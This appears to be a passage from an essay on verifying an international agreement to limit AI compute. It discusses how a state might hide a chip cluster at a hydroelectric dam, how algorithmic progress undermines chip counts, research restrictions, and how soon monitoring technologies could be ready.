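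The AI Futures Project has described one case of cheating in detail, in which China hides smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station. In one version of the scenario, the covert project has computing power equal to about 500,000 H100s, out of 200 million worldwide in early 2029. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 500,000 would need about 700 megawatts. Newer chips might need half as much power for the same work.

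Satellites can spot the construction, power lines and cooling equipment of an ordinary site that size. Building the site at a hydroelectric station would hide much of this evidence, because the station already has power lines and its river can carry away the heat. Analysts could compare the station's water flow with the electricity it delivers to the grid, but the missing power would be only a small part of a very large dam's output.

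A site with hundreds of thousands of chips may be hard to keep secret because it needs builders, electricians and AI researchers, and one of them might report it. Baker and colleagues discuss how to protect whistleblowers from a state that wants to silence them. The verifier would need this protection most in a country that controls its citizens' travel and communications, but it would also be weakest there.

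### Better algorithms

Even a perfect count of chips becomes less useful as training methods improve. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, then after five and a half years the hidden project, with 1/400 of the world's computing power, could train a model that would take the whole world's computing power today. Progress at that rate would also cancel a thousandfold slowdown on monitored chips in a little over six years.

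*Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that a project with the hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve and whether the hidden project learns about the improvements. Progress under Plan A is meant to come mainly from adding chips, because chips can stay in inspected buildings while ideas spread too easily. But the plan also requires research sites to publish their methods, so the hidden project would get many of the new ideas without doing the research itself.

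An agreement could also restrict research, as MIRI's proposed treaty would. Taps and replay could help monitor large experiments at declared sites, but they would not detect a researcher working out an idea on paper or testing it on a few unmonitored chips. The verifier would have to interview researchers, watch where they work and encourage colleagues to report violations. *Introducing Plan A* warns that stopping algorithmic progress completely could require measures that seem authoritarian.

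Kokotajlo argues that a small hidden cluster wouldn't make an agreement useless. If such a cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the large AI companies could do it in months, so having no agreement would be even more dangerous. I find this a convincing reason to want a slowdown, but it doesn't make the hidden cluster easier to find.

Adding chips also makes it more dangerous if a country openly leaves the agreement, because that country would have more computing power to race with. Plan A would let each side destroy the other's new data centres. Chips could stop working unless the rival country kept sending them a code. Or the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the rival could seize the sites with less risk of a world war. Both methods go well beyond verification and would be harder to negotiate than a network tap.

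### How soon could it be ready?

| System | Time needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Simple traffic alarm | A couple of person-weeks | Sarbakysh and Moskvin |
| Taps at the edge of a building | Weeks or months | Cankaya |
| Plan A's monitoring technology | 1–2 years | *Introducing Plan A* |
| Taps on copper links inside racks | At least a year before production | Cankaya |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | About 3 years | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |
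| Guarantee processors in new chips | 3.7–7.9 years | Petrie and Aarne |

These times aren't directly comparable. The estimate of a couple of person-weeks is for software that a hostile prover could fake. Cankaya's weeks or months are a design requirement, not a forecast, and nobody has yet built a complete tap that both sides could trust. The estimate for Plan A covers only developing the technology. The two countries would still have to install it and move chips into inspected buildings.

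Money seems unlikely to cause the delay. 80,000 Hours estimates that the initial hardware for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. Large technology companies together spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI infrastructure.

Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If that is right, the table's estimates imply that proofs of training and guarantee processors would arrive too late, and that Plan A's technology would be ready in time only if development started by the end of 2027.
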